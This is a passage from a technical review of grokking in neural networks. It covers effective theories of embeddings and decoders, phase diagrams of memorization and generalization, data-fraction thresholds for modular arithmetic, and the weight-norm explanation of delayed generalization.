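The agreement on the threshold is the most precise result, but it is weak evidence for this particular effective loss. Linear algebra settles whether a training set determines a line, so any process that ended with all the implied parallelograms would have the same threshold. The predictions specific to this loss are about paths and times, and they match less closely.

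### What the theory leaves out

The effective theory leaves out the decoder, so it has no training accuracy and cannot describe memorization. It predicts that the embeddings will eventually form a line whenever λ_3 is positive, but real networks with ample data can fit the training pairs with embeddings that have almost no structure. The theory predicts when generalization happens, and a small λ_3 makes it late. This counts as grokking only if the decoder has fitted the training data much earlier, which the theory cannot predict.

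Liu and colleagues compare the embeddings to particles that attract one another, and the decoder to an environment that exerts outside forces on them. They expect worse representations when those forces are strong.

A second gap in the theory is modular addition, the task researchers most often use to study grokking. As noted earlier, a full set of exact parallelograms would make all the embeddings for this task coincide.

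The effective loss doesn't favour a circle as the next best arrangement either. Suppose the training data is the full modular table and the embeddings sum to zero. For each answer s, the p vectors E_i + E_{s−i} average to zero, with indices taken modulo p. Penalizing the differences between these vectors is then equivalent to penalizing their squared lengths, apart from a constant factor. Over all answers, the squared lengths add up to

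Σ_{i,j} |E_i + E_j|² = 2pZ₀

Dividing by Z₀ leaves a constant, so the effective loss is the same for a perfect circle as for random points, and its gradient with respect to the embeddings is zero. This counts a + b and b + a separately, but for odd p, counting them once changes only the constant. When part of the table is missing, the loss is no longer constant, but which embeddings have lower loss depends only on which cells are missing.

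Trained networks do form circles, so the missing influence must come from the decoder. On a circle with p = 12, the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 4) both have the answer 6. Their embedding sums point in the same direction, but the second is 1.7 times as long as the first. So the pairs don't form a parallelogram, and an injective decoder would have to give them different outputs. A decoder that depends only on the direction of the sum can give them the same output.

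Liu and colleagues recognized this limitation. The decoder in their modular example divided the plane into regions like "pizza slices", and they suggested that distance should depend on how differently the decoder treats two points. Two points in the same slice would then be close, and the four embeddings could form a parallelogram by that measure. They did not develop the idea into a new effective loss. (One of the two algorithms described later in the report takes its name from such slices.)

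### Putting the decoder back

Baek and colleagues included a simple decoder in the second half of GenEFT, their 2024 paper on learning yes-or-no relations. They treated embeddings as interacting particles, which they called repons, and looked at two that should end up in the same place, such as 4 and 7 when the task is to compare remainders after division by 3. Close to the two points, they approximated the decoder by a straight line with slope A. In one dimension, with r as half the distance between the embeddings, the motion is

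dr/dt = −η_x A²r

dA/dt = −2η_A Ar²

where η_x and η_A are the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder. Both r and A shrink, and the outcome depends on which reaches zero. If r does, the two embeddings merge and the network has learned that they are equivalent. If A does, the decoder has become flat between them and gives both the same output while they remain apart. The training loss is then zero without any useful structure, which is the memorized solution that the MIT theory lacks.

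A conserved quantity determines the outcome from the start:

C = A²/(2η_A) − r²/η_x

Differentiating C and substituting the two equations gives zero, so C stays constant. If C is positive, r must reach zero, and if C is negative, A must reach zero. C is more likely to be positive when the embeddings learn quickly and the decoder learns slowly. For random starting values of A and r with equal spread, the formula gives a 73% chance of merging when the embeddings learn ten times faster than the decoder, and 14% when the decoder learns ten times faster. This fits the earlier MIT experiment with p = 4, in which faster-learning embeddings formed more parallelograms.

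The paper's larger experiments don't confirm the formula in the way the paper says they do. In the formula, the outcome depends on the ratio η_x/η_A, so raising the embeddings' learning rate should always help. But Baek and colleagues describe a boundary on which one learning rate falls as the other rises, and give a rule of thumb that the product of the two rates must stay below about 10⁻⁷. By that rule, raising the embeddings' learning rate can prevent generalization.

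Merging pairs of points doesn't explain circles. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, proposed forces that do, for addition modulo 17 with two-dimensional embeddings. His network adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a ReLU layer, much like the MIT toy model. The forces act between the sums of different training pairs:

- Clustering pulls two sums together if they have the same answer and pushes them apart if they don't. The repulsion is stronger at short distances, where the decoder has little room to separate the two answers.
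- Alignment turns sums with the same answer towards a common direction from the origin, and turns sums with different answers away from each other.

The MIT effective loss contains only the attraction. Muşat argues that alignment occurs because weight decay keeps the weights and biases of the ReLU layer small. Each neuron then switches on near the origin, and mainly its direction can still change.

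Muşat trained 100 networks at each of four strengths of weight decay. The embeddings formed either grids or circles, and the number of circles rose from 0 to 18 as weight decay increased. Networks with circles averaged only 60–77% test accuracy, though this was higher than for other arrangements. He then simulated 17 particles under the proposed forces, without a network, and they formed the same kinds of grids and circles. Doubling the alignment force raised the number of circles from 17 to 56 in 100 simulations, and halving it eliminated them.

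The simulation shows that these forces are enough to produce the shapes. It is weaker evidence that the same forces act in a real network, because Muşat chose their formulas by reasoning about simplified decoders rather than deriving them from the training loss. He also held the mean and variance of the particles fixed, as the MIT theory does.

In a later paper, Muşat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, derived the motion of the embeddings from the loss, for a two-layer network with squared error. He made the opposite assumption to the MIT group. Where their decoder in effect stands still, his adjusts instantly and is always the best possible one for the current embeddings. With very small weight decay γ, the embeddings then move so as to lower

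γ(‖E‖² + ‖W‖²)

Here ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared embedding weights, and ‖W‖² is the same sum for the smallest second layer that fits the training data exactly. Embeddings with a regular structure can reduce the total because a smaller second layer can then produce the right answers.

Muşat simulated this motion for p = 37 with 70% of the pairs as training data. By construction, the simulated network fitted the training data perfectly from the first step. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The embeddings formed circles. A theory of the embeddings alone can therefore reproduce both the delay and the circles, as long as it accounts for what the decoder needs.

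Measurements on trained networks fit a fast decoder better than a stationary one. Chou and colleagues divided networks into a final linear layer and the layers before it, and found that before grokking, the final layer adapts to the training examples faster than the earlier layers improve.

The choice of decoder also changes the predicted time. The MIT formula, 1/(λ_3η), depends on the data and the learning rate η but not on weight decay. In Muşat's theory, the weight decay γ multiplies the entire loss, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηγ). Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derived the same scaling from a different argument in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. In their account, weight decay prevents the network from fitting its targets exactly, and the small remaining error keeps changing the features after training accuracy peaks. They trained ordinary layered networks on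 modular addition at 84 × 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and a transformer at 42 × 45, and found this scaling in both. They also note that some linear models with fixed features follow it, so the timing alone can't show that a network is learning features.

### How much data generalization requires

The threshold of 0.4 came from tables of ten numbers. Baek and colleagues later related the threshold more generally to the amount of information in the task. If there are N possible relations of a given kind, identifying the right one takes b = log₂N bits. A yes-or-no sample provides at most one bit, so a learner needs at least b samples. For 30 elements, identifying an ordering such as "greater than" takes about 108 bits, and therefore at least 12% of the 900 possible samples. Identifying a division into three classes takes only about 48 bits, or at least 5% of the samples.

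Random samples often repeat information from earlier ones. As a rough approximation, Baek and colleagues assume that each sample reveals one of the b bits at random. A given bit then remains unknown after m samples with probability (1 − 1/b)^m, and learning 90% of the bits takes about 2.3b samples. That is 27% of the data for the ordering and 12% for the three classes. The critical fraction therefore depends on the task, even when the number of elements is fixed.

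Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, showed that it also depends on the stage of training. Early on, the weights of a wide network hardly move from their starting values. The network then behaves approximately like a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new pair by comparing it with the training pairs, using a measure of similarity that doesn't change during training. (Later sections call this lazy training.)

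The researchers proved that such a kernel method needs a constant fraction of all p² pairs, however large p is. With less data, its expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. The proof relies on symmetry. The network receives arbitrary symbols, so its initial similarity measure can't fit the true addition table better than one with scrambled labels. It would have to work for all the scrambled tables at once, which no fixed measure can do with little data. They also proved that the kernel method can fit the training data perfectly if the network is wide enough, so early memorization without generalization is expected.

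Much less data is enough once the features change. For a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs, Mohamadi and colleagues proved that about p^(5/3) training pairs are enough, provided the network fits them by a wide margin relative to its largest weight. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table, or about 22% for p = 97 and 10% for p = 970. With an amount of data between the two requirements, the network can memorize at first and generalize only after its features have changed, which is one reason grokking occurs.

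The comparison is weak because the early-stage result concerns squared error, and a network can have a large squared error while giving the right answer the highest score. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, and their paper does not establish whether a similar limit applies to accuracy.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derived both the features and the data requirement from the equations of training. Tian divided the training of a two-layer network into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. Next, the gradient reaching the hidden layer begins to carry information about the answers, and each hidden neuron learns a feature independently. Finally, the neurons interact, which pushes similar ones apart and directs learning towards missing features.

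In the middle stage, each neuron climbs an energy function that depends only on its own weights:

ℰ(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

Here X contains the training inputs, Ỹ contains the correct answers with their averages subtracted, and σ is the neuron's nonlinear function. The energy is high when the neuron's average output varies widely between answers. A linear neuron can't achieve this on the full table, because each number appears equally often with each answer, so its average output is the same for every answer.

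Tian found every local maximum of this energy for neurons that square their inputs. For modular addition with an odd modulus p, each maximum is a wave of a single frequency k, whose value at the number m is a combination of cos(2πkm/p) and sin(2πkm/p). This cosine and sine are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so the circular structure that the MIT effective loss can't produce follows from the training equations, at least for this network.

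Tian then asked how many samples are needed to preserve these maxima when only part of the table is available. For modular addition, a number of random samples proportional to p log p is enough with high probability, so the required fraction of the table falls roughly as (log p)/p. Random sampling can't do much better, because a number that never appears in the training data can't get a useful embedding, and it takes on the order of p log p random pairs before every number has appeared. In Tian's experiments, the boundary between memorization and generalization followed the predicted curve for prime and composite moduli and for several products of smaller groups.

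The theorem gives how the threshold scales but not its exact position, which also depends on how the network is trained. With p = 127, Tian's networks trained on 20% of the table learned the wave features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 they ended at a different maximum, which had higher energy and did not generalize. Both kinds of maximum can exist for data sets near the threshold, and a smaller learning rate is more likely to keep a network near the one that generalizes.

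*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) also implies that 0.4 is not a general constant. The paper considers all the networks that fit the training data by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weight norm. For modular addition, and for every other finite group in which order doesn't matter, it proves that even the worst of these networks approaches 100% accuracy on unseen pairs as the table grows. This holds for any fixed training fraction above zero, including 1%. The theorem describes the solutions that weight decay is thought to favour eventually, so it doesn't cover whether training reaches one or how long that takes.

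Gu and colleagues also showed how much generalization depends on the table having a rule. They considered Latin squares, in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, as in the table for modular addition. They proved that no method can reliably predict a fixed share of the missing cells in a randomly chosen Latin square from the visible ones once the table is large. In their experiments with 97 symbols, all 30 networks trained on relabelled addition tables generalized, with a median test accuracy of 100%. Another 24 networks trained on irregular Latin squares fitted their training data equally well but got less than 0.14% of the unseen cells right, below chance.

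## Four outcomes of training and the settings that produce them

A theory without a decoder can't explain why a network memorizes first and generalizes late, so Liu and colleagues trained the toy model with many combinations of settings. They sorted the runs into four outcomes, or phases, according to when accuracy first passed 90% on the training data and on the test data. The last column gives an invented run for each phase.

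| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two | Invented run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps | training at step 800, test at step 1,400 |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more | training at step 800, test at step 30,000 |
| Memorization | yes | no | – | training at step 800, test accuracy still 40% at step 100,000 |
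| Confusion | no | no | – | training accuracy still 35% at step 100,000 |

The thresholds are conventions, and they classify some runs in surprising ways. A network that would generalize at step 120,000 counts as memorizing. So does OpenAI's best-known example of grokking, the run on division modulo 97, because its test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000. Shabalin and colleagues similarly argue that the memorization phase in the MIT group's experiment on handwritten digits (covered in the next section) is really grokking with an even longer delay. The 1,000-step limit is also fixed regardless of how quickly a network fits its training data, so a network that fits at step 50 and generalizes at step 900 counts as comprehension, even though it takes 18 times as long to generalize as to fit.

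### Competition between the embeddings and the decoder

The toy model can lower its training loss by moving the embeddings into a regular arrangement, or by adapting the decoder to the embeddings wherever they are. The gradient that moves the embeddings comes from the remaining error, so it fades once the decoder has fitted the data.

Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder separately on ordinary addition with p = 10. Models with a fast decoder and slow embeddings memorized the training data. Models with a very slow decoder and fast embeddings eventually generalized, but took a long time because the decoder was slow to learn the outputs. Comprehension required embeddings that learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

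An appendix to their paper contains a simplified version of this competition, for a linear decoder and two embedding sums with the same answer. In one dimension, it reduces to the pair of equations that Baek and colleagues later used, with r now half the distance between the sums and A still the decoder's slope. The sums attract each other in proportion to A²r, as before, but weight decay γ on the decoder adds a term to the equation for A:

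dA/dt = −2η_A A(r² + γ)

The extra term makes A shrink faster, which weakens the attraction. Since A falls at least as fast as e^(−2η_Aγt), r cannot drop below its starting value times exp(−η_x A₀²/(4η_Aγ)), where A₀ is the starting slope. If the learning rates are equal and A₀ = γ = 1, the distance between the sums shrinks by at most 22%.

That limit is too strict for a real network, whose decoder has to keep some slope to tell different answers apart. But it shows how weight decay on the decoder can hinder the embeddings. If the decay is even stronger, the decoder can't even fit the training data.

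### The phase diagrams

In physics, a phase diagram shows whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas under conditions such as temperature and pressure. Liu and colleagues drew similar diagrams with the decoder's learning rate on one axis and its weight decay on the other, keeping the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001. The diagrams covered addition, with either regression or classification targets, and the group S3. The training sets had 45 of the 55 samples for addition and 24 of the 36 for S3. Both fractions are well above their respective critical values of 0.4 and 0.5, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the differences within a diagram.

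All three diagrams contain all four phases. A fast decoder memorizes with little weight decay and ends in confusion with strong weight decay. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorization, so the researchers inferred that it seems to be an undesirable phase caused by badly tuned settings.

Grokking's position between the other two outcomes is weak evidence, because it nearly follows from the definitions. If the delay grows smoothly as the settings change, some settings must have a delay longer than 1,000 steps but short enough to fit in the training budget, and those count as grokking.

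The addition diagrams also use only ten test samples, so exceeding 90% accuracy means getting all ten right. The sums 0, 1, 17 and 18 each come from a single pair. A random split puts at least one of these pairs in the test set 56% of the time, and the network then never sees that pair's sum during training. Anyone repeating the experiment therefore needs to choose the split carefully. Shabalin and colleagues reproduced the toy diagrams, examined how consistent the phases are across data splits and starting weights, and proposed smoothed diagrams.

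The MIT group varied three more settings for addition:

- **Batch size**, the number of examples used for each step. With a slow decoder, large batches led to comprehension and small ones to grokking. The researchers compare this to growing a crystal, which requires gradual cooling without disturbance. In the OpenAI experiments on S5, by contrast, noise in training helped generalization.
- **Initialization scale**, here the range of the starting embeddings only. A smaller range helped. The researchers suggest that closer particles are more likely to interact, but in their own equations the attraction weakens at short distances. The conserved quantity C that Baek and colleagues found offers a better explanation, because a smaller starting distance makes C more likely to be positive, and the points then merge.
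- **Weight decay on the embeddings.** This made little difference.

### The transformer test

To test whether these results held beyond the toy model, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, with 256-dimensional embeddings. When the embeddings and the rest of the network had the same training settings, the transformer grokked. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs, reproduces this setting using half the addition table as training data. In that reproduction, training accuracy passed 99% after 93 passes through the data, and test accuracy passed 90% after 1,637.

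As mentioned earlier, the embeddings formed a circle in a two-dimensional plot when the MIT transformer generalized. The researchers also measured the embeddings' effective dimension,

exp(−Σ_i σ_i ln σ_i)

where σ_i is the share of the embeddings' spread along the i-th principal component. If the spread is equal along n directions, the effective dimension is n, so it is 2 for a perfect circle. Across 100 random starts, it rose until the network generalized and then fell sharply. The researchers take this to mean that the decoder comes to rely on a few directions and in effect discards the others. Because most of the fall came after generalization, it looks more like a clean-up than the cause.

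They also found that much of the final structure was already visible in the starting embeddings, along the directions that mattered most at the end of training. This is not very surprising, because 53 random vectors in 256 dimensions will almost always form any chosen pattern, including a circle, along some pair of directions. It is harder to explain why training enlarges the embeddings along those particular directions.

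Dropout switches off a random share of neurons at each training step. With strong dropout in the decoder, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps and grokking disappeared.

Weight decay on the decoder also sped up generalization considerably, although it had not helped in the toy model. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from the size of the embeddings. The toy model's embeddings were single numbers, while the transformer had far more capacity than it needed, so weight decay pushed its decoder to become simpler. They left this for further work. The two experiments also differ in architecture and in whether the addition wraps around, so they don't isolate the effect of embedding size.

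### A larger map from 2026

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) tested 384 combinations of settings for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. The combinations covered addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, three widths, four training fractions from 30% to 97%, four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03, and weight decay of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. Kataria ran each combination once, for up to 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that didn't break down numerically, 297 exceeded 95% test accuracy.

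With weight decay of 1 or more, nearly all runs generalized at every learning rate. At 0.1, fewer than 60% did. Kataria also fitted a formula for the number of steps to generalization:

T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) γ^(−0.64)

Here H is the width and D is the training fraction. Doubling the training fraction cuts the time to about a quarter, about the same as multiplying weight decay by nine. Doubling the width cuts it by only about 17%. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in log T, or 82% with terms for interactions between settings. Its exponents for learning rate and weight decay are smaller in magnitude than the −1 in the 1/(ηγ) scaling from the previous section. One likely reason is that the fit includes runs that generalized almost at once, where the slow process behind that scaling has little time to act.

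In the new map, as in the 2022 transformer results, networks generalize earlier with more weight decay. The gap between fitting and generalizing shrank by more than a factor of ten as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 3, which is consistent with a progression from memorization through grokking to comprehension. But the map has no border between comprehension and grokking, because Kataria uses "grokked" for every run that generalized, however quickly. One of these settings generalized at step 300 in all five repeated runs, which the MIT group would call comprehension. Each network had a single learning rate, so the study doesn't test the competition between embeddings and decoder, and its highest weight decay is well below the 10 or 20 used in the toy diagrams.

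Kataria conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1, memorization is stable and generalization is suppressed however long training lasts. The study's own results count against this, since many runs at 0.1 did generalize. Other work from 2026 puts the change elsewhere. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, estimated the border for a transformer on addition modulo 97 at 0.016, about 60 times lower. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found very different ranges for two networks on the same task:

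| Study | Network and optimizer | Nearly all runs generalize from | Weight decay too strong at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria | two hidden layers, AdamW | 1 | not reached by 3 |
| Verma | transformer, AdamW | about 0.1 | 10 |
| Manir and Rupa | transformer, AdamW | 0.1 | not reached by 5 |
| Manir and Rupa | four-layer network, plain gradient descent with momentum | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The optimizer accounts for part of the spread. With AdamW, even small gradients can produce large updates, so the weight decay has to be stronger to counteract them.

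The border between memorization and generalization also depends on learning rate and training time. When Pracher and colleagues stopped training their layered networks at 24,000 steps, the border also followed the 1/(ηγ) scaling where weight decay was weak, so halving the learning rate required doubling the decay. Very strong decay prevented generalization, and even stronger decay prevented fitting as well, much like the confusion phase in the toy diagrams.

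Some runs classed as memorizing may generalize if trained for longer. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks with a weight decay of 0.1 generalized after about 98,000 steps when learning two tasks at once and about 152,000 when learning three, which is just over Kataria's limit. Networks without weight decay did not generalize.

Maps based on one run per setting can also mislead near a border. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights from ten or more random starts per setting. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalized rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and hence the rounding errors, reversed the outcome of 49 out of 300 runs but hardly changed the overall share that generalized.

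### Whether bad settings are to blame

The MIT dropout result shows that better settings can prevent grokking in a network that would otherwise show it. A high learning rate can also prevent it. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the networks that generalized at learning rates of 0.003 and above did so within 1,000 steps. But networks learned the same four operations at all six learning rates and never learned two more complex ones, so the learning rate affected only the delay.

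Tuning helps less when data is scarce. Manir and Rupa trained on only 20% of the table, and even the best weight decay in their sweeps left average delays of about 24,000 steps for the transformer and 25,000 for the four-layer network. Both delays count as grokking under the MIT thresholds. Manir and Rupa tuned only weight decay in these sweeps, so dropout or other changes might have shortened the delays further.

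Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) dispute the MIT claim in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, a paper mainly from Delft University of Technology. They argue that the network's design and the data determine which set of weights gives a low training loss and which set gives a low test loss. The training settings determine only the path through these sets. If the two sets nearly coincide, a network that fits the training data also generalizes, and no choice of settings can produce grokking.

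Their main experiment changed only how they split the table for addition modulo 97. Their transformer grokked when they trained it on a random half of the table. When they always put a + b and b + a on the same side of the split, test accuracy stayed low in all ten runs, although the training set was about the same size.

The second split gives the network less information because it includes only 50% of all pairs, while a random half includes at least one order of about 75%. The data clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't show that other settings would also have failed. A random 30% of a table covers nearly the same share of pairs, 51%, and 575-lab trained a transformer that reached 100% test accuracy on addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table. The larger modulus may have helped, since larger tables tend to need a smaller share of their cells for training.

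In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues mapped the phases of a single task, x^y modulo 1997, at increasing table sizes. The smallest table limited x and y to numbers below 97, and the largest to numbers below 1997. As the table grew, memorization disappeared from the map and comprehension appeared. This supports their view that with enough data, bad settings no longer lead to memorization. The experiment is weaker evidence about grokking, which did not appear in the maps at any table size.

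The two accounts are partly compatible. Tian and colleagues accept that when the data is sufficient but the two sets of weights still differ, the same network can show either comprehension or grokking depending on its settings. The toy diagrams fit this description. They used 82% of the addition table, but that was only 45 examples, and in the batch-size experiments the decoder had about 1,000 weights per example. Bad settings therefore explain grokking fairly well when better ones are available for the same data. This explanation does not generalize well, because the settings that avoid a delay depend on the amount of data, and close to the minimum amount there may be none.

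## The weight-norm explanation of delayed generalization

The toy phase diagrams show which settings produce a delay, but not what changes inside the network during it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues proposed that the delay is the time the weights take to shrink. They describe the state of a network by one number, its weight norm w, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They argue that a network that starts with too large a norm can fit the training data quickly but generalizes only after weight decay has reduced the norm.

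The group's first theory modeled only the embeddings. The new one tracks the weight norm, which measures the overall size of all the network's weights, and at first ignores how the embeddings are arranged. Every network has a weight norm, so the explanation can also be tested on networks trained on images and text.

### The reduced loss

The training loss of a network with 100,000 weights depends on 100,000 numbers, far too many to plot. Liu and colleagues reduce them to one. They fix the norm at w, which confines the weights to a sphere of radius w, and look for the point on that sphere with the lowest training loss:

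θ*(w) = the weights θ with ‖θ‖ = w that minimize ℓ_train(θ)

The reduced losses are the training loss and the test loss at that point:

ℓ̃_train(w) = ℓ_train(θ*(w))

ℓ̃_test(w) = ℓ_test(θ*(w))

The test data does not affect θ*(w), so the reduced test loss measures how well a network with norm w generalizes once it has fitted the training data as well as that norm allows.

The researchers multiply the standard starting weights by a factor α, the initialization scale, and train the network. After every step they rescale all the weights to restore their original norm. Repeating this for many values of α gives the two curves.

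An invented model with two weights, u and v, can be solved exactly. It predicts u·x₁ + v·x₂, and the correct answer is always x₁. The only training example is x = (1, 0) and the only test example is x = (1, 1), so the correct answer to both is 1. With squared error, the training loss is (u − 1)² and the test loss is (u + v − 1)².

If the norm is below 1, the best choice is to put all of it into u, so u = w and v = 0. Above 1, the model can fit the training example exactly with u = 1, and the rest of the norm has to go into v, which the training example doesn't constrain. Then v² = w² − 1, and the losses are:

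| Norm w | Reduced training loss | Reduced test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

### The L, the U and the Goldilocks zone

The training losses in the table fall and then stay flat, in an L shape, while the test losses fall and then rise, in a U shape. Liu and colleagues found the same shapes in real networks and named their explanation the LU mechanism. They call the range of norms around the bottom of the U the Goldilocks zone. In weight space, this zone is a shell around the origin, and w_c is the norm at which a network with shrinking weights reaches it.

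The course of training depends on which side of the zone the network starts on. On the small side, the training and test losses are both high and fall as the norm grows. The gradient of the training loss is large and drives the norm up, so the network fits the training data and generalizes at about the same time. On the large side, the training loss is flat at its minimum. The network soon fits the training data but does badly on the test data, and the gradient almost vanishes. After that, only weight decay moves the network towards the zone, and it acts slowly.

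The same picture explains why more data shortens the delay. If the two-weight model also trains on x = (0, 1), with answer 0, the data constrains v as well. Both reduced losses become (w − 1)², so the training loss is also U-shaped. If the model starts with too large a norm, the training gradient then reduces it, so weight decay isn't needed.

*The Goldilocks zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2018) introduced the term "Goldilocks zone" and defined it by the curvature of the loss. Fort and Scherlis found a thick shell in weight space where the loss curves upwards in most directions, and standard starting weights lie within it. When they trained networks on random low-dimensional slices of spheres with different radii, accuracy was poor on spheres smaller or larger than the shell. This experiment resembles measuring the reduced loss, but it restricted the directions in which the weights could move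 as well as their norm.

The two zones are therefore defined differently. The older one also depends on more than the norm. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) reports that rescaling the logits before they are converted to probabilities can produce the excess of upward curvature at any starting norm.

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), Lyu, Jin and colleagues object that neither group explains why a narrow zone of good norms should exist. Such a zone is puzzling for commonly used ReLU networks. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies every logit by the same power of c. The highest logit remains the highest, so any set of predictions possible at one norm is possible at every other.

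The norm can still affect which of those sets of predictions training finds. With squared error, the outputs must match targets of a fixed size, so a network with very large weights can fit the data only if the weights' contributions mostly cancel on the training examples. Those contributions need not cancel on other examples, just as the first training set does not limit v in the two-weight model.

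The definition also has a weakness, because many weights of the same norm on the flat floor of the L fit the training data perfectly but can have different test losses. The measured U therefore depends partly on the starting weights and the optimizer, which affect which of these weights training reaches. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they commonly observe the U shape but have not proved it in general.

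### How long the norm takes to shrink

The LU mechanism gives a formula for the delay. Once the network has fitted its training data, the gradient is close to zero, and each step of weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ. After n steps, the norm has fallen from w_0 to

w_0(1 − ηγ)ⁿ ≈ w_0 e^(−ηγn)

With time measured as t = ηn, this is w(t) ≈ w_0 e^(−γt). Setting w(t) equal to w_c gives

t ≈ ln(w_0/w_c)/γ

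or ln(w_0/w_c)/(ηγ) training steps.

For example, a network might start at twice w_c with a learning rate of 0.0003. With γ = 0.03, the norm takes ln 2/(0.0003 × 0.03), or about 77,000 steps, to reach the zone. With γ = 1, it takes about 2,300. Starting at four times w_c would only double each figure, because the time grows with the logarithm of the starting norm. The strength of the decay therefore has a much larger effect than the starting norm.

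The calculation assumes decoupled weight decay, as in AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. If the decay came from a penalty in the loss instead, Adam would rescale it along with the rest of the gradient, and weights with large gradients would shrink less than others.

Conventions for γ also differ. Loshchilov and Hutter's formula doesn't multiply the decay by the learning rate, so under their convention γ = 0.03 would halve the norm in 23 steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factor used here, 1 − ηγ, and derives upper and lower bounds on the delay with the same logarithmic form.

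Liu and colleagues tested how the delay depends on γ, using a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and a network trained from α = 9 on images of handwritten digits. The delay was proportional to 1/γ in both cases.

They also noted that this closely resembles an earlier result on ordinary image classification. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, measured how many steps a network needs to come within half a percentage point of its best test accuracy. With plain gradient descent, the number of steps was proportional to 1/(ηγ), where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay, as ηγ varied by a factor of a million. This held for a small layered network trained on 512 images of digits and for large image networks. Those networks had no long plateau followed by a sudden jump, so a delay proportional to 1/γ is not specific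 to grokking. The delay supports the idea that weight decay controls how long generalization takes, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the test loss.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the training gradient stays at zero while the weights shrink. If all the weights shrank by the same factor, a ReLU network without biases would produce smaller outputs but the same predictions. For the network to generalize, the gradient has to keep correcting the fit so that some combinations of weights shrink more than others.

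Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) analysed this process in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. They call the MIT explanation appealing but informal, and prove a version of it for very weak decay and infinitely small training steps. The weights first move as if there were no decay, until they reach a set of points where the training loss is at a minimum. Then, at times of order 1/γ, they drift along this set in the direction that lowers the norm fastest:

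dθ/dt = −γP(θ)

Here P keeps only the part of the pull that leaves the training loss unchanged. Because P can only reduce the pull, the norm falls no faster than e^(−γt) during the drift. If w_0 is the norm at the start of the drift, reaching w_c therefore takes at least ln(w_0/w_c)/γ. For small γ, changing γ changes the speed of the drift but not its path, which is why the delay can be proportional to 1/γ even when it is longer than the simple exponential formula predicts.

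The two-weight model illustrates the difference. Suppose it has fitted its training example and has a norm of 2, so u = 1 and v = 1.73. The training data holds u close to 1, and only v decays freely. v takes a time of 2.85/γ to fall to 0.1, where the test loss is about 0.01. Halving the whole norm by pure decay would take only 0.69/γ. At the learning rate and weaker decay of the earlier illustration, these times are 317,000 and 77,000 steps.

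Boursier and colleagues assume that the weights stay bounded without weight decay. This excludes classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, when the network can separate all the classes, because it can then keep lowering the loss by enlarging its logits. Their theorem also shows only that the weight norm falls late in training. It doesn't prove that the test loss falls with it.

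Lyu and colleagues obtained a sharper result for binary classification. They considered smooth networks in which scaling the weights scales the output by a fixed power, started them from very large weights with an initial output of zero, and proved that the network's behaviour changes abruptly around

t = (ln α)/γ

This is the MIT formula with α in place of w_0/w_c. Until then, the length of the weight vector falls as αe^(−γt) while its direction hardly changes, because very large weights need to turn only slightly to fit the training data. Near this time, αe^(−γt) is no longer large, and the direction has to change. The delay therefore ends when the weights have shrunk to about standard size, and this result does not assume a Goldilocks zone.

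Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, with a learning rate η of 0.002 and a weight decay γ of 0.0001. The network had fitted the training data by about one million steps, and its test accuracy jumped at roughly ten million. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights to 37% of their size every 1/(ηγ) steps, which is five million here, so the jump came after about two such periods. The formula therefore predicts the time of the jump to the right order of magnitude for a plausible starting norm.

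### Inducing grokking on other data

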